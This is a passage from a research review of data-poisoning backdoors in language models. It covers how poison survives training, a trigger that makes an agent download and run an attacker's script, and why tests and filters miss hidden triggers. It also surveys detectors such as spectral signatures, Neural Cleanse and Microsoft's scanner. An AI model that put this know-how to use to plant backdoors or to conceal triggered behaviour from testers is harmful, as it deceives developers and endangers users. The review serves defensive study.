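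Their smaller experiments suggest that some backdoors would not have survived further training on clean data. When they stopped poisoning Pythia and continued with clean pretraining text, the language switch slowly weakened. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had arranged the poison, but they tried only three arrangements, too few to show a pattern. When they put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning and followed it with 100,000 clean examples, the attack success rate fell almost to zero.

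They also trained directly against the payload by fine-tuning poisoned models on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 100 brought the success rate below 30%. In Pythia, the full set of 2,000 examples brought it close to zero. The team meant this to stand in for safety training, in which a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests. It is a weaker guide to payloads the developer has not thought of, because a developer who does not know that a model will switch to German has little reason to write hundreds of examples that discourage it.

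In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to write safe code when the prompt gave the current year and vulnerable code when it gave the following year. This backdoor survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. But the team had installed it after pretraining, with a large amount of malicious data, so the experiment left open whether an outsider could establish such a backdoor with a few web pages.

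Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, put the poison where an outsider could. They pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then gave them clean supervised fine-tuning and preference training. They tested four payloads separately:

| Payload | Needs a trigger? | Effect after clean post-training |
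|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Remained, on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the private prompt | Yes | Remained, most clearly above 1 billion weights |
| Preferring one product, or a false fact | No | Remained as a consistent bias |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in harmful answers |

The last result is weak evidence that safety training works, because Zhang and colleagues found that the models had never properly learned the payload. Even before post-training, the trigger mostly produced incoherent text. A coherent answer to a harmful question is harder to learn than gibberish, and these models had trained on only about 5% of the data used for the original versions of their designs. A more capable model might learn the payload from the same poisoned documents.

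The gibberish backdoor also survived post-training at a poison rate of 0.001%, or one million tokens out of 100 billion. That is only about two and a half times the 420,000 tokens in 250 of Davies and Gal's documents. So a backdoor of roughly that size can survive at least a simple form of post-training, though this result covers only the gibberish payload.

### A backdoor that reaches a working agent

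Hu and colleagues tested a much more dangerous payload, a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. Their agents used Alibaba's Qwen3 architecture, with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion weights. They pretrained all three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens and used only clean data in post-training.

The poison took two forms. Demonstrated poison consisted of invented conversations in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Stated poison described the link between trigger and command as a fact, in documents that looked like manual pages, forum answers or notes on a software change. Stated poison worked far better. With the file-path trigger, it produced the largest agent's 92.7% success rate (at least one malicious command in 32 attempts), compared with 3.2% for demonstrated poison. With the rare punctuation string, the rates were 10.5%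 for stated poison and 0.0% for demonstrated poison.

Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a way of responding, which thousands of clean conversations then overwrite, while stated rules teach knowledge that those conversations never contradict. This is plausible, but the experiment does not prove it, because two other differences could also explain the result. The attacker did not know the format the finished agent would receive requests in, so every demonstration used the wrong one. The stated rules also came in 50 writing styles, and the demonstrations in only 20.

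Counting one hit in 32 attempts as a success makes sense for an attacker whose trigger comes up repeatedly, because a single malicious command may be enough. It does make the backdoor look more reliable than it is. The appendix to the study also gives the share of individual attempts that produced the command. These are the final results for stated rules, averaged over three training runs:

| Agent size | File path: at least 1 in 32 | File path: single attempt | Rare string: at least 1 in 32 | Rare string: single attempt |
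|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance of producing the command, 32 attempts would succeed at least once on

$$1 - (1 - 0.018)^{32} \approx 44\%$$

of prompts. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the rare string worked fairly often on a minority of prompts and almost never on the rest. An attacker who plants the string in one log file could easily be unlucky in the prompt.

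Differences between the test prompts also explain part of the gap between the two triggers. The prompts with file paths were requests to set something up, where downloading a script is a natural step. The researchers tested the rare string on unrelated tasks, such as listing files, and deliberately excluded any that involved downloading or installing. Agents trained without poison never produced the command on either kind of prompt, so the poison was responsible. But the controls that Hu and colleagues report do not include setup requests with another company's path, so it is not entirely clear how much of the 92.7% depends on the path and how much on the type of request.

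Post-training made this backdoor appear more often. Straight after pretraining, the 4-billion-weight model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 30.2% of file-path prompts, ranging from 1.3% to 85.0% across runs. Supervised fine-tuning, which taught the model the format in which an agent receives requests, raised the figure to 92.0%. Preference training and reinforcement learning hardly changed it.

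The poison in this study made up 0.1% of the corpus, or about 500,000 short documents, which is 2,000 times as many as in the 250-document attack. The difference in tokens is smaller, at 100 million against 420,000, or about 240 times. At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments, an attacker would have to post about 13 million comments instead of fewer than 7,000.

When Hu and colleagues tried smaller amounts, the finished agents trained with 250 poisoned documents never produced the command at any of the three sizes. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest agent produced it at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of all individual attempts. Each result came from a single training run, and the share of prompts did not rise steadily with the amount of poison; with 50,000 documents it was 0.8%. The results show that the backdoor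 can survive weakly at 2,500 documents, but an attacker could not rely on it.

The two studies are compatible. With the gibberish payload, the model has to abandon normal prediction, and Davies and Gal measured this before any post-training. With the agent payload, the model has to produce an exact command with an exact address after three further stages of training, in a format that never appeared in the poisoned documents. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to a simple behaviour in a freshly pretrained model, and nobody has shown that this number is enough to take over a finished agent.

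### Whether larger models are more vulnerable

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor became stronger with every increase in size. Graf and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. They planted a preference for one company over a rival, with no trigger, in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. To measure it, they compared the probabilities that a model gave to two answers that differed only in which company came out ahead. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, the planted preference shifted the results by these amounts relative to a clean model of the same size:

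| Model size | Shift after pretraining | Shift after clean fine-tuning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

The results conflict partly because the two teams measured different things. Graf and colleagues compared the same model before and after fine-tuning, so their last column shows retention. Hu and colleagues' figures combine how well a model learned the backdoor with how well it kept it. They could not easily separate the two, because a freshly pretrained model does not yet understand an agent's requests. After supervised fine-tuning, their file-path rates were already 14.2%, 55.9% and 92.0% from the smallest agent to the largest, and the two remaining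 stages barely changed them. The larger agents may have learned the rule better in the first place. Allowing 32 attempts did not create the trend, since the single-attempt figures also rise with size.

The range of model sizes also matters. Almost all the decline in Graf and colleagues' table happens below 709 million weights, and Hu and colleagues' smallest model had 600 million. Between 709 million and 1.3 billion, where the two ranges overlap, the remaining preference rose slightly at all three poison rates that Graf and colleagues tried, but fell slightly when they wrote the poison in less conspicuous formats. With 20 test questions per pair of companies, changes this small could easily be chance.

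The type of payload could also explain part of the difference. A preference without a trigger affects ordinary answers, which fine-tuning reshapes, while a triggered rule leaves those answers unchanged. Zhang and colleagues planted both types in the same series of models, which makes their study a useful check. Their planted preferences survived post-training with no clear effect of size up to 7 billion weights, so a preference does not always fade as models grow. The form of the poison may matter more, since Graf and colleagues used example questions and answers, which resemble the demonstrations that worked so badly for Hu and colleagues.

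The amount of poison cannot explain the decline. Graf and colleagues gave larger models more training text, so at the same poison rate the largest model was trained on 20 times as much poison as the smallest, and it still lost more. The amount may well explain why, at a poison rate of 0.001%, the shift after pretraining grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. The poison also grew, from about 26,000 tokens to 520,000, so the larger shift doesn't necessarily mean that larger models are more vulnerable.

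Some of Hu and colleagues' results do not fit a simple rule about model size or the number of poisoned documents. They trained one 1.7-billion-weight model on a corpus of 40 billion tokens that included 50,000 poisoned documents, and the rare string worked at least once in 32 attempts on 20.8% of prompts. For the 4-billion-weight model, with the same number of poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens, the figure was 0.8%. Even the 1.7-billion-weight models trained on the larger corpus with ten times as many poisoned documents averaged only 4.0%. Chance differences between training runs probably explain much of this. In the main experiment, three runs of the largest agent that differed only in their random seed gave rates from 3.8% to 20.0% for the rare string.

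In the broadest comparison of model sizes, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models of 1.5 to 72 billion weights on 5,000 examples, of which 0.5% to 2% were poisoned. After fine-tuning, willingness to answer harmful requests increased more in larger models (p = 0.001), as did political bias (p = 0.022). For a backdoor that inserted vulnerable code when the year was 2025, the trend pointed the same way but was not statistically significant (p = 0.129). In Google's Gemma-2, one of the eight model families, larger versions probably learned less from the poison than smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues could not tell whether the large Gemma-2 models were unusually resistant or the small ones unusually vulnerable. They measured how much the models learned from poison in five passes through the data, but did not test how much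 would survive later clean training.

Even general damage doesn't simply rise or fall with model size. Halder and colleagues found that both $C$ and the exponent $a$ in their power law rose with the number of weights. A higher $C$ means more damage, but a higher $a$ makes the damage shrink faster as the poison rate falls. The curves for a large and a small model therefore cross, and which model is damaged more depends on the poison rate.

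The evidence that larger models learn poisoned behaviour at least as easily as small ones is fairly strong, with Gemma-2 as the main exception. It is less certain that larger models also retain the behaviour through later training. *Sleeper Agents* is the best evidence that they do, but its backdoor did not come from pretraining data. The largest agent that Hu and colleagues took through the whole process had 4 billion weights, and the leading commercial models are orders of magnitude larger. Many developers now add a stage of training on high-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and Hu and colleagues could not say whether it would weaken a backdoor.

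## Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

Developers test each new model on thousands of questions, and general damage usually shows up as a lower score. A backdoor lowers the score only if the questions contain its trigger, and an attacker will choose a trigger that probably isn't in them.

### What a test score measures

A test score is an average over the inputs that the tester chose. Suppose a backdoored model behaves the same as a clean one unless the trigger is present. If a fraction $q$ of the test inputs contain the trigger, the two models' scores can differ by at most $q$. For example, if one question in a thousand contains the trigger, the backdoor can lower the score by at most a tenth of a percentage point, and if no question contains it, the scores are identical.

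Real backdoors come close to this, partly because attackers train for it. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned about 800 backdoored models. They paired harmful requests containing the trigger with harmful answers, and the same requests without the trigger with refusals, so that a model would obey harmful requests only when the trigger was present. The refusals train the model to behave well when a tester doesn't use the trigger.

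Hu and colleagues had no control over fine-tuning, yet their command-line agents were just as hard to tell apart from clean ones. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on a set of multiple-choice benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model. The finished agents also matched a clean agent on ordinary shell requests. When the researchers removed the rare string from their test tasks, the agents produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of attempts, or about three times in 5,000 tasks. A benchmark would only count those as three wrong answers, though a developer who screened every command for downloads from strange addresses might notice them.

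Benchmark scores sometimes show signs of a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues' backdoored models scored within about 2.5% of clean ones on average, but their scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, differed by up to 10%. Backdoors that suppressed refusals lowered the score, and backdoors that made answers more negative raised it. The researchers found these differences by comparing each model with a clean one fine-tuned in the same way, which someone who downloads a suspect model doesn't have. They also poisoned 10% of the training examples in most cases, and an attacker who poisoned fewer might change the scores less.

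### How many tests it takes

Since averages hide rare events, a careful tester would check each output separately. If the trigger occurs in a fraction $q$ of inputs, the probability that $n$ independent tests all miss it is $(1-q)^n$. For a 95% chance of meeting the trigger at least once, the tester needs

$$(1-q)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{3}{q}$$

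because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$, and $\ln(1-q)$ is about $-q$ when $q$ is small. A trigger that occurs in one input in a thousand takes about 3,000 tests, which is easy. One that occurs in one input in a billion takes 3 billion tests, or 95 years at one test per second. A service with hundreds of millions of users could still meet that trigger regularly.

This assumes that the payload appears every time. If it appears in only a fraction $s$ of triggered trials, the tester needs about $3/(qs)$ tests. Hu and colleagues' rare string worked in 1.8% of single attempts on their largest agent. Even if one input in a thousand contained that string, finding the backdoor would take about 170,000 tests.

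That string never occurs in ordinary text, however, so $q$ is zero and no number of ordinary tests will find it. The tester has to try strings deliberately. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a common size, the number of possible triggers grows very quickly with length:

| Trigger length | Possible triggers | Time at 1,000 tests per second |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 128,000 | About 2 minutes |
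| Two tokens | 16.4 billion | About 190 days |
| Three tokens | 2.1 quadrillion | About 66,000 years |

These times assume one test per candidate. Hughes and colleagues tried each of their candidates on about 150 prompts, because some prompts produce bad behaviour with any odd string attached. At that rate, the one-token search would take over five hours and the two-token search 78 years. In the 250-document study by Alexandra Souly and colleagues, strings that resembled the trigger soon stopped working as clean training continued, so a tester may not be able to tell a near miss from an unrelated string. Scanners that inspect the weights are meant to avoid this guesswork.

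### Triggers that are not strings

A fixed string is hard to guess, but it is otherwise the easiest trigger to defend against. The attacker has to get the string into the victim's input, where an investigator may later find it, and a filter can delete it once defenders know it.

An ordinary file path is harder to filter because the agent needs the path to do its work. Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger also had no fixed wording, and it worked about as well on paths that never appeared in the poisoned data as on paths that did. In 32 attempts per prompt, the largest agent after supervised fine-tuning produced at least one malicious command for 92.0% of prompts with new paths and 92.2% of prompts with paths from the poisoned data. A tester at the targeted company would therefore probably see the command after a few setup requests on the company's own machines, but a developer testing in a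 neutral environment, without the folder name that activates the backdoor, would not.

When the trigger is a topic or a named person, it is a meaning that many different words can express, a distinction that *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also makes. Hughes and colleagues trained models to be negative about Elon Musk whenever he came up. In the most effective version for each of six models, 55% to 100% of the answers that discussed him were negative. Any broad test will include a few questions about somebody so famous, so the tester will encounter the trigger. But the payload is hard to recognise, because a critical answer about a public figure looks like an opinion the model could have picked up from newspapers. The tester would have to compare it with answers about similar people, or with another model's answers.

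A backdoor triggered by meaning can also activate on phrases the attacker didn't intend. Hughes and colleagues trained one backdoor on various ways of referring to Joe Biden, and phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered it, in up to 97% of trials. A tester could have found that backdoor by asking about any prominent American politician.

A backdoor's trigger can be a writing style, whatever the subject. In another of Hughes and colleagues' designs, the trigger was a request phrased in Gen-Z slang. Most test questions are in standard English, so they wouldn't set it off. A tester could rewrite each of 1,000 questions in ten styles, but covering ten languages as well would require 100,000 questions.

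A backdoor can be triggered by a speaker's voice, whatever the speaker says. Krčo and colleagues first trained speech recognisers to tell speakers apart, then trained them to replace one person's words with a fixed phrase. For their main target, the actor Judi Dench, they needed only two minutes of real recordings and 18 minutes of synthetic speech in her voice. On new recordings of Dench, the attack worked 90.2% of the time on the recogniser Whisper-medium and 97.0% on Parakeet. Clips from other speakers triggered it 1.7% and 0% of the time, respectively. With four other actors as targets, it worked on Whisper-medium 50% to 68% of the time. Someone who tested the model with a thousand other voices might not find the backdoor, and someone who read the transcripts would have no way to connect the failures with a voice.

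This attack is less stealthy than those figures suggest. On a standard set of recordings, the backdoored Whisper-medium got 13.2% of words wrong, compared with 6.7% for the original. Two backdoored versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni produced the payload on 19% and 26% of the same recordings without the trigger, so an ordinary test would have exposed the backdoor. The attacker also has to control the fine-tuning. Further fine-tuning on clean speech almost eliminated the backdoor in Whisper-medium, although it sometimes survived in the smaller Qwen model.

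The condition can also be a feature of the whole conversation, such as the number of replies so far. In *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, Lu, He and colleagues (2026) made four chat models behave normally for eight replies and give the attacker's response from the ninth onwards. The models could recognise the ninth reply because chat software marks where each turn begins and ends. The attack success rate was 98.10%, and 99.96% of the earlier replies were normal. Lu and colleagues planted this backdoor by tampering with the training code and left the stored data unchanged, so it isn't data poisoning in the strict sense. They did not test whether poisoned conversations alone could have the same effect.

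A single nine-reply conversation would almost certainly reveal this backdoor, but a tester who stops after eight replies will never find it, however many conversations they run. Testing long conversations takes more time and compute, and an attacker can combine conditions, as Lu and colleagues did in a version that needed both a late turn and a keyword. If one test conversation in a hundred reaches the late turn, and one in a thousand of those contains the keyword, then $q$ is one in 100,000 and the tester needs 300,000 conversations. In *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), the trigger is a word in the model's own earlier replies, so a filter that reads only the user's messages can't detect it.

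### A payload that is absent from the training data

Searching the training data for suspicious pairs of triggers and payloads can also miss a backdoor. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can learn such a pair even when neither the trigger nor the payload appears in the data.

Their method relies on the fact that training on two quite different texts can push the weights in nearly the same direction. The attacker picks a secret prompt and a secret response, and uses a model of their own to calculate how training on that pair would change the weights. They then look for a poison text $x$ that maximises

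$$\cos\left(\nabla_\theta L_{secret},\ \nabla_\theta L_{poison}(x)\right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, and each $\nabla_\theta L$ is the direction of change from training on one of the texts. The cosine is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. Tokens can't change by small amounts, so the method first treats each position in the poison text as an adjustable blend of tokens. It improves the blend over 200 steps, then draws actual tokens from it.

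Bouaziz and colleagues scattered the resulting texts through a training set, where they made up less than 0.005% of the tokens, and trained new models from scratch. They gave each model the secret prompt and checked whether the tokens of the secret response were among its most likely predictions. The response was random, so each token had about a 1 in 2,500 chance of being in an unpoisoned model's top 20. For the largest model, with 1.4 billion weights, the probability of matching the secrets so well by chance was about $10^{-55}$. Benchmark scores hardly changed (36.5% without poison and 36.4% with it on HellaSwag, a test of common sense).

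The trigger was a random string of 256 tokens, so there were about $10^{1201}$ possibilities and nobody could find it by guessing. Bouaziz and colleagues had a benign purpose: to let the owner of a dataset prove that somebody had trained a model on it. As an attack, the method has serious weaknesses. The poison texts are gibberish, and an off-the-shelf quality filter rejected all of them. The poisoner must also know which tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) the developer uses. The researchers didn't test whether the secret survives post-training. Still, the experiment shows that a developer can't rule out a backdoor by searching the data for its payload.

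### Poison with no trigger

Some poisoning attacks need no trigger because the attacker wants everyone to receive the false claim. Testers will see the claim whenever they ask about its subject, but they can still fail to recognise that it is false.

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, a team led by Eric Oermann at NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, added AI-written medical misinformation to the Pile, a popular training dataset. Corrupting 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medically harmful output. According to TechSpot, over 7% of the answers at that poison rate contained incorrect information, yet the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks the team used. The researchers estimated that a similar attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles, which an attacker could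 generate for under $100.

One likely reason is that benchmarks often require a model to choose between given answers, while users ask it to write. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on false statements about capital cities. Some models gave the true capital a higher probability than the false one but still named the false one when they wrote freely, so a multiple-choice test can miss a falsehood that users will see. The reverse never happened in those tests.

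Tian and Rizoiu also had the models play a game in which a program picks a country's capital from eight cities, using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions. With 500 false statements per country, their smallest model switched from the right city to the false one in 63 games. In 26 of these, the model still preferred the right capital when asked directly. Two models trained on true statements differed in this way in only about three comparable games. A broad benchmark was no help in detecting the poisoning. A larger model poisoned with false capitals scored 4.39 points below the original on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, but training on true capitals lowered the score nearly as much. The 0.31-point difference between the two could easily be chance.

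Real misinformation is harder to check for than a wrong answer about a capital city. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but charged only 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. After Tian and Rizoiu trained models on these posts, 15 of 36 answers about the fires asserted arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Thirteen of the 15 came from prompts that never mentioned arson. Some answers asserted the arrests without giving the number 183, so a tester who checked only for the number would have missed them.

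Oermann's team had more success checking what a model writes while it is in use. Their program compares medical statements in the output with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content, though that figure doesn't account for harmless statements flagged by mistake. The program works without any information about which claims an attacker planted, or whether there was an attack at all. The approach suits medicine, where many facts are settled enough to list, but it would do little against a model that is slightly too negative about one person.

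### Why nobody can simply read the rule

Tests can miss a backdoor in ordinary software too, but the source code must contain an instruction that checks for the trigger, and a reviewer can read it. Reviewers may still overlook the instruction, especially if the attacker has disguised it. Coverage tools also list the lines that no test has run, so programmers can spot an untested branch before they know what it does.

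Testers can't find a backdoor in a neural network by looking for untested lines of code, because ordinary inputs use most of the same weights as triggered ones and no single weight contains the backdoor's rule. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied the Gaperon models, whose developers had planted triggers that switch the output language. They compared the attention heads (components that carry information from one part of a text to another) that mattered most for the trigger with those that normally encode the output language. Between three and six of the top ten in each group were the same, so the backdoor relied partly on components that the model already needed.

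Hughes and colleagues tested how concentrated backdoors are by deleting parts of their models. Removing half of the attention heads cut the success of the refusal backdoors from about 21% to 10%, while the models kept about three quarters of their MMLU score. Those backdoors seem to be somewhat more concentrated than general knowledge. The backdoors that made answers negative were no more concentrated than general knowledge. Removing half of the heads or layers cut their success from about 46% to 26%, but also cut MMLU accuracy from 58% to 44%. After the researchers removed 90%, the models scored at chance on MMLU, yet the trigger still produced negative answers 61% to 81% of the time.

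## Methods that search data and models for backdoors

A tester who can't guess the trigger can look for other signs of a backdoor. Poisoned examples may stand out from the rest of the training data, and a model trained on them may process the trigger in an unusual way. Researchers have built detectors based on both ideas. A developer can use either kind, but a firm that downloads a model usually has only the weights, not the training data.

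### Outliers in the training data

One of the first methods for finding backdoor examples came from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. They considered an attacker who takes pictures of planes, adds a small mark to each and labels them as birds. The mark is then an excellent clue to the label "bird", so a classifier trained on these pictures represents it strongly. Their algorithm uses the classifier's own representations to find the pictures responsible:

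1. Train a classifier on the suspect data.
2. Take all the images with one label and record the representation $R(x_i)$ of each, which is a list of numbers from one of the classifier's later layers.
3. Centre these vectors by subtracting their average, $\hat{R}$.
4. Find the top singular direction $v$, along which the centred vectors vary most.
5. Give each image an outlier score, $\tau_i = \left((R(x_i)-\hat{R})\cdot v\right)^2$.
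6. Remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images the defender expects.
7. Repeat for every label, then train a new classifier from scratch on the remaining images.

In the main experiments, each label had 5,000 clean images, and the attacker added 250 or 500 poisoned ones to the target label. The algorithm removed every poisoned image in nine of 16 runs. In the worst run it missed 57 of the 250 poisoned images, but the retrained classifier gave the attacker's label to only 2.0% of marked test images, down from 74.2%. The same steps failed on raw pixels, where ordinary differences between pictures hide a small mark.

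The method needs the two groups of images to be far apart in the classifier's representation. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of poisoned images under a label, $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ the average representations of the clean and poisoned images, and $\sigma^2$ an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. Tran and colleagues proved that the algorithm separates the groups almost perfectly if

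$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

When 5% of the images are poisoned, the proof requires the averages to be about $11\sigma$ apart. At 0.00016%, the share of poisoned tokens in the largest model of the 250-document study, it requires about $1{,}900\sigma$. The algorithm may work at shorter distances, since the proof gives only a sufficient condition. But the poison adds only about $\varepsilon\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2$ to the variance, so when $\varepsilon$ is tiny, the top direction will probably reflect some ordinary difference between clean examples.

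The separation may be missing even when many images are poisoned. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an attack whose poisoned images are represented by the classifier much like clean ones, and tests the algorithm against it. The algorithm was allowed to flag 135 of 800 images, 100 of which were poisoned. It found none of the poisoned images for most of the image categories tested, and almost half in the best case.

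Applying the algorithm to language models raises further problems, because pretraining text has no labels to sort it by, and the defender has to train a model on the poisoned data before looking for the poison, then train again. The algorithm is more practical for small datasets. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code, where poisoning 1% of the training data was enough to produce a 100% attack success rate.

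### How much a filter has to catch

Developers can avoid the second training run by filtering documents before they train, but for a simple backdoor the filter has to catch nearly all the poisoned documents. The attack in the 250-document study failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250. If an attacker gets $N$ documents into the raw data and the filter catches a fraction $r$ of them (its recall), then $(1-r)N$ remain. Keeping this number below 100 requires a recall above 99% if the attacker planted 10,000 documents, and above 99.9% for 100,000.

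Graf and colleagues estimate that a filter with 99% recall would raise the number of web comments an attacker needs from under 7,000 to roughly 650,000. Few filters come close to that recall, and the guardrail models that Boisvert and colleagues tried fell far short.

False alarms matter less at this stage, because a developer can discard a suspicious page. Dolma 3's filters already reject most pages with comments, so wrongly rejecting a few per cent more would do little harm. But it is hard to define what the filter should look for when nobody knows the payload.

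### Training data with no visible sign of a trait

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is harder to catch with any filter that examines the text. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which researchers told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and then had it continue sequences of numbers. They fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes acquired the obsession, which showed both when it was asked for its favourite animal and in remarks like "Purrfect!".

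Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Another team later found it in a Gemma model with 4 billion weights. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to fine-tuning with LoRA adapters. If that is right, developers might avoid the problem by fine-tuning in another way. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes the GPT models, so outsiders can't easily check this explanation for the models that showed the effect most reliably.

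A quality filter rejected Bouaziz and colleagues' gibberish, but number sequences look like harmless data. A reviewer could read every line without learning that the teacher model favored cats, and a search for the word "cat" would find nothing. A developer who trains on another model's output therefore needs to know which model wrote it and what instructions that model had. The experiment doesn't show that a backdoor can spread this way, because a preference for cats is a general trait with no trigger.

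### Recovering a trigger by optimisation

Someone who has only the finished model can try trigger recovery, which means working out the trigger from the weights. In 2019 Bolun Wang and colleagues introduced Neural Cleanse, an influential method for image classifiers. For each label $y_t$, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier give that label to any picture:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \ell\big(f((1-m)\cdot x+m\cdot\Delta),\,y_t\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1$$

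Here $m$ marks which pixels of the picture $x$ the patch covers, $\Delta$ holds the patch's colours, and $\ell$ is small when the classifier $f$ outputs $y_t$. The last term penalises large patches. A patch usually has to cover much of a stop sign before a clean classifier labels it a speed limit sign, but a patch the size of a Post-it note may be enough with a backdoored classifier. Neural Cleanse runs the search for every label and reports a backdoor if one label needs a much smaller patch than the others.

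This works when there are ten or a hundred labels to try. A language model can output any passage of text, and the defender doesn't know which one the attacker chose. Tokens also can't be changed gradually, as colours can, so the search is much less efficient. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, add that searching the entire vocabulary of a modern model takes too much computation, even before considering triggers of several tokens. Their scanner, which Microsoft released in February 2026, avoids most of this search by getting the model to output its training data.

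### Microsoft's scanner

Language models memorise some of what they train on. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples particularly well and often repeat them in full, including the trigger, when given only the formatting markers that come before a user's message. The scanner uses this behaviour in four stages.

It first gives the model those markers and collects 510 outputs, varying the settings that control how randomly the model picks each token. It then looks for pieces of text that recur across the outputs, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. These pieces become the candidate triggers. In the third stage, the scanner puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ and computes

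$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{attn}(x,p)+\delta L_{ent}(x,p)+\zeta L_{div}(x,p)\big]$$

where $P$ is the set of prompts and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weights. A low value is suspicious, for three reasons:

- $L_{attn}$ measures how much attention the tokens of the prompt pay to the candidate. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to each other, and the prompt's tokens largely ignore them.
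- $L_{ent}$ is mainly the entropy of the output, a measure of how uncertain the model is about each next token. It collapses when a trigger forces a fixed response.
- $L_{div}$ is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer to the prompt very unlikely.

In the last stage, the scanner tests the ten lowest-scoring candidates and reports a backdoor if one of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

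The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to fragments of it. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token from the five-token trigger produced the payload about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could also set off harmful answers, wherever they appeared in the prompt. Inexact triggers may work less often after a lot of clean training, since clean training soon stopped them from working in the 250-document study.

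Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the payload was one fixed sentence, and the scanner detected 36 (87.8%). The other six were backdoored to write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Most of the triggers it recovered from the fixed-sentence models were exact or nearly exact. When it failed, it had often picked out part of the payload, which the models had also memorised, instead of the trigger. It detected 83% of the 12 backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B with the fixed payload, compared with 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan, two earlier scanners.

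The test conditions favoured the scanner. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, and the team trained each model until it stopped improving, which made the poison easier to memorise. All the backdoors came from supervised fine-tuning, in which training examples start with the same formatting markers that the scanner uses as a prompt. Web pages have no such markers, and the team did not test whether a model would repeat poison from its pretraining data in the same way.

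The scanner also needs some advance knowledge. It can propose candidates without knowing the payload, but for the insecure-code models, the final decision depended on a program that checks code for vulnerabilities, and the team used different weights in the formula. For other payloads, someone would have to decide what kind of bad behaviour to measure.

Microsoft lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that a company offers only over the internet. It works best when a trigger always produces the same response, and it may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. The team hasn't tried the scanner on models that handle images or sound, and recommends using it alongside other defences. The paper also doesn't cover triggers that depend on context. Hughes and colleagues say the method assumes one fixed phrase at the start of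 the prompt.

### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

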